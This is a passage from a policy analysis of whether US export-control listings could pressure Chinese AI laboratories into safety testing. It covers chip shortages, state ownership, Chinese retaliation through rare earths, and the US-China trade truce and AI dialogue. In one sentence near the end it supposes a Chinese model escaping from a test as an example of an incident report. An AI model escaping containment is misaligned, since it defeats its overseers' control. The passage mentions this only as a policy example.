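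This is the main situation in which state backing doesn't remove the pressure. Unfortunately for a safety regulator, the laboratory the state favours is likely to be the one with the biggest training runs.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

If chip shortages hold Chinese laboratories back, their models should trail the best American ones, and they do, but only by months. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

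Individual tests can make the gap look much smaller, as they did for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's K3 in mid-2026. But developers choose which results to advertise, and a test on which most good models score near the maximum can't separate them well. Public scores also don't cover models that companies haven't released. American companies have released newer models since July, so those comparisons are already out of date.

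Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited Nvidia chips, so neither the American lead that supporters of export controls can cite nor the small gap that critics can cite shows how much the controls achieved. American companies also have more money to spend on training, so they would probably have stayed ahead for a while even without the controls. The gap may be small because the controls had holes, not because computing power doesn't matter. Chinese developers bought chips before the controls took effect, rented more abroad, and in some cases allegedly smuggled chips or copied American models.

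Followers also need less computing than leaders. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the research that Scher and colleagues cite, it falls by a factor of 3^(7/12), or about 1.9, in seven months. A laboratory that had learned the better methods could therefore match an American model seven months later with about half the computing. It could stay seven months behind indefinitely with half its rivals' computing, as long as its supply grew as fast as theirs.

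Moonshot's expected delays and Zhipu's price rises are better evidence of the effect of chip shortages than test scores are. But this evidence concerns chip supply in general, and most of the shortage would remain even if BIS took every laboratory off the Entity List.

### Private laboratories, state companies and secret projects

A private laboratory with state help still has owners who want to make money. Moonshot and MiniMax have foreign customers, and their founders may care about selling shares or hiring people who studied abroad. If their government stays neutral, they could decide that outside tests are worth the trouble. They might also try to leave China. Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, the Chinese government opened a review of the deal, so moving abroad hadn't put the company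 beyond that government's reach.

At a state-owned company, the government appoints the senior managers and can accept losses that private investors wouldn't. In 2024 China Telecom, one of China's three big state-owned phone companies, said it had trained a model with a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. The New York Stock Exchange had removed its shares in 2021 because of the American securities ban, and American regulators had revoked its licence to offer phone services in the United States. Adding it to the Entity List would therefore cut few remaining American ties. Sanctions on its foreign banks could still hurt its international business, but a manager in Beijing would be unlikely to let in safety inspectors to protect that business without approval from above.

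A secret state project has no customers, shareholders or public accounts, and perhaps not even a name that BIS could list. It can still run short of chips, memory and the machines that make them, and it depends on skilled people, some of whom might disclose what they know. Export controls on the whole country could slow the project, but listing it would add almost nothing. Threatening to list it would be pointless because the people running it would never expect the US government to trust them with the chips.

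| Developer | Who decides whether to accept tests | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory with state help | Its founders and investors, unless the government forbids it | Loss of foreign sales and investors, rented computing and chips |
| State-owned company | Managers appointed by the government | Loss of business and bank loans abroad, and chips |
| Secret state project | The government | Shortages of chips and chipmaking machines, leaks, and agreements between governments |

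Pressure on private laboratories could push training towards state companies and military institutes. If listings made it impossible for Moonshot to train large models, Beijing could move the company's researchers and chips to one of these. The resulting project might be smaller, but outsiders would know less about it. A safety regulator should count that loss of visibility as a drawback, even if the listings slowed Chinese AI as a whole.

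One safety advantage of close state control is that Beijing could impose tests on every laboratory in the country, which no American listing could do. A deal over a state-backed laboratory would probably involve both governments, as ZTE's did. Drezner's research suggests that threats work badly in bargaining with Beijing, but Beijing might accept tests that it considered useful for its own security.

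### Whether slowing a developer is enough

Supporters of strict controls can reasonably say that none of this matters much, because they don't need a Chinese laboratory to agree to anything if they can keep it from getting enough chips. Constraint doesn't depend on the laboratory proving compliance or the government promising to lift restrictions, and the Consortium's figures suggest that it works more often than coercion. State money is also least useful against a chip shortage.

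They can add that a slower rival makes it easier to regulate at home. If American developers are seven months ahead, a six-month pause for safety tests would leave them one month ahead. If tighter controls widened the lead to a year, the same pause would leave them six months ahead. On this view, a listing can help safety even if it doesn't change how foreign models are trained, as long as the government uses the extra time for safety work. If American companies use that time to train faster instead, the listing helps them commercially but doesn't improve safety.

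The main reply is that shortages speed up the search for substitutes. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of successful attempts to change behaviour came in the first year of sanctions, while more than 60% of failures lasted over three years, which gave targets time to adjust. Huawei used that time to find domestic suppliers. Each chip a laboratory learns to replace also reduces the loss Washington can threaten next time. If that loss, *L*, fell from $2 billion to $1 billion for the invented laboratory, a 50% chance of being listed would no longer make it comply, even without state help.

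A laboratory short of computing power may also use less of it for safety tests, which compete with training for the same chips. There is no good evidence yet on whether this happens.

The substitution argument is strong against broad chip controls but weaker against listing one more laboratory. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, five years before BIS listed Huawei, and this year it turned away American chips it could have bought. China would keep building its own chip industry whether or not Washington listed Moonshot.

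How much substitution matters also depends on when dangerous models are likely to appear. If they could arrive within two or three years, a delay now may be worth a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035. If the danger is more than a decade away, Washington would be giving up influence over Chinese developers before it needed that influence most.

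## Retaliation and the trade truce

A government can also defend a listed developer by retaliating against the country that listed it. On 2 December 2024 BIS added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. The ban gave American manufacturers that needed the metals a reason to oppose further listings, though it did not restore what the listed companies had lost.

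### China's means of retaliation

China's commerce ministry can bar foreign companies on its "unreliable entity list" from all trade with China and from new investment there. It listed 11 American entities in April 2025, though Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). In September 2025 it added three more for military cooperation with Taiwan, as Associated Press' *China sanctions 6 U.S. companies as trade frictions continue* (2025) reports.

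The ministry also has an export control list, which cuts listed foreign companies off from Chinese "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In June 2026, after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its 1260H list, the ministry put ten American companies on the export control list. Global Times' *China rolls out curbs on US military-related entities* explains that the ban applies to anyone in the world who might pass Chinese-made dual-use goods to the ten companies. Two of them, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build a rare-earth supply outside China. The finance ministry also barred government buyers from purchasing the products of 46 American companies, including Lockheed Martin.

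Most of these targets were defence companies, which sell little to China, so the penalties were more a signal than serious economic pressure. Similar penalties would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic even less, since neither offers its models in China. To hurt the United States economically in response to a safety-based listing, Beijing would have to target American companies with Chinese customers or factories, such as Apple and Tesla, or those that need Chinese minerals.

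China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 covers people and organisations that help make or carry out sanctions against China. The government can freeze their property, refuse them visas and forbid anyone in China to deal with them. In August 2026 it put six American organisations on its countermeasures list for supporting sanctions over Xinjiang, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). They included Verité and the Responsible Business Alliance, which check working conditions in factories. The same day, China banned dealings with Compliance Testing, an American company that it accused of assisting the US communications regulator, and suspended some factory inspections by American certification bodies.

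An AI safety regime would depend on organisations of this kind. If Washington made removal from the Entity List conditional on an outside audit, Beijing could put the auditor on the countermeasures list, and the laboratory would then break Chinese law by hiring it.

Rare earths give China much more leverage. Companies need them for electric motors, wind turbines and missile guidance. Estimates of China's share of world refining range from about 70% (Exame, *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA*, 2026) to 91% (Freedom Bunker, *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation*, 2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare earths and for magnets made from them.

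In October 2025 China announced a much broader rule. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a foreign-made product if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of its value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) adds that China would have refused licences for military users and for companies on its control lists. The rule closely resembles the American foreign direct product and *de minimis* rules, but the American *de minimis* threshold is usually 25%.

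### Caught between two laws

Suppose OFAC blocks Moonshot and threatens foreign banks that keep serving it. A Singapore bank with branches in New York and Shanghai holds Moonshot's account. If the bank keeps the account, it could lose access to dollars. If it closes the account, Moonshot could sue it in a Chinese court, because the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies. The Chinese government could also add the bank to the countermeasures list, and the bank would then lose its Chinese customers.

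China's blocking rules of January 2021 apply when a foreign law stops a Chinese company from doing business with a third country. If Washington threatened a Chinese cloud company for renting computing power to a blocked French developer, the commerce ministry could order the company to ignore the threat. If the company cut off the developer anyway, the developer might be able to sue for its losses. The company could ask the ministry for an exemption, but it would have to admit that it wanted to obey the American rule.

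Banks have tended to comply with US sanctions to keep their access to dollars. After OFAC blocked Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, in 2020, she said she had no bank account and the government was paying her salary in cash, even though Chinese state banks have large businesses in Hong Kong. China passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in 2021 but never extended it to Hong Kong.

European companies behaved similarly in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran and the EU forbade them to comply. Deutsche Telekom, which earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled the phone contracts of an Iranian bank in Germany. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that such a company may have to prove it had another reason for cancelling, but that judges must also weigh what it would lose by keeping the customer. A bank that wanted to drop Moonshot would therefore have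 reason to disclose as little as possible about its motives.

Companies that sell goods in China have less choice. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, had to avoid cotton from Xinjiang to comply with an American import ban. China investigated it for boycotting the region and put it on the unreliable entity list in February 2025. A server maker with a large Chinese business could face the same conflict over a listed laboratory. It would probably obey the American rule, because it can't build AI servers without American chips, but it would have a strong reason to persuade Washington not to list the laboratory.

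### The Affiliates Rule and the rare earths

The Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, became part of a larger bargain within six weeks.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule | |
| 9 October 2025 | | Announces the rare-earth rule for goods made abroad |
| 10 October 2025 | Threatens an extra 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software | |
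| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends the October rare-earth rule and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for about a year |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends the rare-earth suspension to the same date |
| 16–23 November 2026 | Issues the rule on rented computing and lists Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies | Threatens countermeasures to the computing rule |
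| 24 November 2026 | | Extends the suspension of the ban on the three metals through January |

China probably took more than ten days to draft a rule as broad as October's, so the Affiliates Rule may explain the timing of Beijing's announcement better than the content of Beijing's rule. The presidents agreed to the truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), the pause also gave manufacturers time to stockpile materials and look for other suppliers.

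Crowell & Moring describes the suspensions as an exchange in which the United States paused the Affiliates Rule and China paused its rare-earth restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no policy reason for the extra two months. It also does not address whether listed companies have stopped using subsidiaries to buy American goods, the problem the rule was supposed to solve.

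China matched the extension the day it took effect. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes this as part of a broader suspension of tariffs and countermeasures. China also continued to suspend restrictions on the 11 entities on the unreliable entity list and on 16 others to which it had stopped dual-use exports.

The truce left China's April 2025 licensing rules for rare-earth exports in force, so Beijing can still slow individual shipments without breaking the truce. Rare-earth exports remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

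Washington got little that it hadn't had before September 2025. It gave up a new restriction, and in return China gave up one it had announced ten days after the American one. But Beijing learned that the US government would, under enough pressure, suspend a measure it had justified on national security grounds.

### The companies that BIS didn't list

The truce also affected the Entity List. The End-User Review Committee approved listings of DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the Commerce Department didn't publish them. *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times in June, reports that BIS had added no entities to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called this the longest gap in more than a decade.

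Unnamed sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS didn't directly answer questions about the delay but said it used many enforcement tools every day.

The unlisted companies were accused of much more concrete things than lacking safety rules. Some had allegedly supplied Russian drones that were recovered in Poland, a NATO member, and dozens had allegedly sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. At least 75 of the Chinese companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. If the government held back listings even for companies linked to the drones, it would probably also hold back a listing for a developer that was missing a safety assessment.

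Chinese commentators welcomed the delay. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, called the delay "a positive signal" for relations.

### What the November listings changed

BIS published the Megaspeed and Apex listings four days after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so the truce doesn't rule out every new listing.

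But all seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and only Apex is known to belong to a Chinese technology group. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* names all seven, and neither DeepSeek nor CXMT is among them. BIS also acted under unusual pressure. Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed had become a front-page scandal, and House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The listings are therefore weak evidence that BIS has resumed listing companies in China.

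China's response was mild. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, three days before the ban was due to resume. Beijing may have decided on this before BIS acted. It also has reason to be cautious, because restoring the rare-earth controls would end the truce, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* points out. China would then probably face higher tariffs again. The two presidents are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, and most of the suspensions run out on 10 January.

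### Whether a tradable penalty is worth having

A developer will take a threat less seriously if it expects its government to bargain the penalty away. The hypothetical laboratory would lose $2 billion if listed and spend $0.6 billion to comply. Without state help, it has a financial reason to comply only if it thinks its chance of being listed is above 0.6/2, or 30%. Suppose the committee is 60% likely to approve the listing, but the White House lets BIS publish only one in three approved listings to protect mineral supplies. The laboratory's chance of being listed is then 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%, so it refuses the safety tests.

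Beijing's threat to retaliate can deter the White House from blocking a Chinese laboratory even if Beijing never carries it out. Blocking one laboratory would cost the American economy very little, but a shortage of magnets could stop car factories. Beijing only has to persuade the White House that blocking the laboratory might lead to such a shortage.

The laboratory could also benefit after BIS listed it, if Washington removed it from the list as part of a deal on minerals. It would get its suppliers back without changing how it trains its models, and other developers would learn to ask their government for help instead of hiring auditors.

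A negotiator could answer that a penalty is also of little use if nobody is willing to trade it. China made concessions to get the Affiliates Rule suspended, so the rule had bargaining value, and Washington could have asked for safety measures instead of minerals. For example, it could offer to leave DeepSeek's listing unpublished as long as DeepSeek let an agreed laboratory test its largest models before release. ZTE settled in 2018 during trade talks between the two presidents, and it still had to accept American monitors and replace its board.

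This is a good argument for using listings as bargaining power, but it holds only if the President uses that power for safety. A mineral shortage can close a factory within weeks, and the owner will complain, while the benefit of a safety test is uncertain and may take years to appear. A President who can trade a listing for either minerals or safety tests will usually choose the minerals. China can also impose new restrictions just to trade them away, as it may have done in October 2025.

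Congress could make a safety listing harder to trade away. In 2017 it passed a law requiring the President to submit any significant easing of sanctions on Russia for congressional review. A similar law could require BIS to publish an approved safety listing within 30 days and let the President suspend it only in return for a stated safety measure. That would make the threat of listing more credible, but if China cut off rare earths, the President would have fewer ways to end the dispute.

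### Talks about AI risk

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to continue it and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another round due in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Bessent suggested the two sides might discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to private groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November he said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

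Sanctions might put these talks at risk. China has suspended talks with the United States over unrelated disputes before. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

The AI talks have survived so far. In October Washington imposed the trade-secrets sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan and ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. China's commerce ministry condemned both measures but asked the United States in the same statement to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A month later Xi told Trump that they should cooperate to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing evidently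 wants the talks for its own reasons and might not give them up over one laboratory.

A safety listing might do more harm to the talks than the October measures did, because it would punish a developer over the subject under discussion. If a Chinese laboratory reported through the incident channel that one of its models had escaped from a test, the report would also be evidence for listing the laboratory, so Chinese officials would have good reason not to report incidents.

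Aviation has a partial solution to this problem. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. The US government could promise not to base a listing on anything it learned through the incident channel, but China would have to trust that promise while other American agencies looked for evidence against the same laboratory.

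The case for sanctions is stronger if Beijing uses the dialogue only to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University says China's approach to the recent summits is to drag things out and keep talking. In that case, Chinese officials might agree to something specific only under a credible threat of listings tied to a clear request.

### Whether allies would join

The United States needs the least help from allies with chips, because the foreign direct product rule already covers advanced processors made in Taiwan. It would need allied governments to stop a listed developer from borrowing in euros, hiring in London or selling subscriptions in Tokyo.

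Some allies and partners have taken similar steps. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on its export blacklist in June 2025, and Japan added Chinese companies to its list of restricted users that September. Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Australia banned its products from government devices a few days later. These governments acted on their own security or privacy grounds, and French or Japanese ministers would probably also want their own reasons to penalise a developer over safety.

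Retaliation can harm allies much more than the United States. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule would have covered Nexperia automatically. The Dutch said they acted because of serious failures in how the company was run, not at Washington's request. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in Europe and elsewhere began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after China began allowing some shipments again.

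Japan is exposed in another way, through its yttrium imports. It received 4,000 kg of yttrium oxide from China in September 2026, compared with 51,000 kg a year earlier, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*. Yttrium protects turbine blades in power plants and aircraft engines, and its price in Europe had risen to about 125 times the Chinese price. China and Japan were also in a dispute over Taiwan, so American export controls don't explain all of the shortage. But the truce between Washington and Beijing had left in place the licence requirements that caused it, and a Japanese government would consider that before joining an American listing.

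Other countries may prefer to keep dealing with a developer that the United States has targeted. Singapore's national AI programme built a 2025 version of its language model on Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight model it could adapt to South-east Asian languages. If the United States listed a laboratory whose models were cheap and useful, governments with no large AI industry of their own would gain little by cutting it off and would lose the use of its models.

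A listing based on safety could still attract more support in Europe than one based on military or commercial grounds. Since August 2025, the EU has imposed binding safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including Chinese and American companies that sell there. Under EU law, regulators could ask a Chinese developer for its safety assessment and restrict its sales if it refused. They would have much less reason to support an American listing while American developers had no equivalent federal duty.
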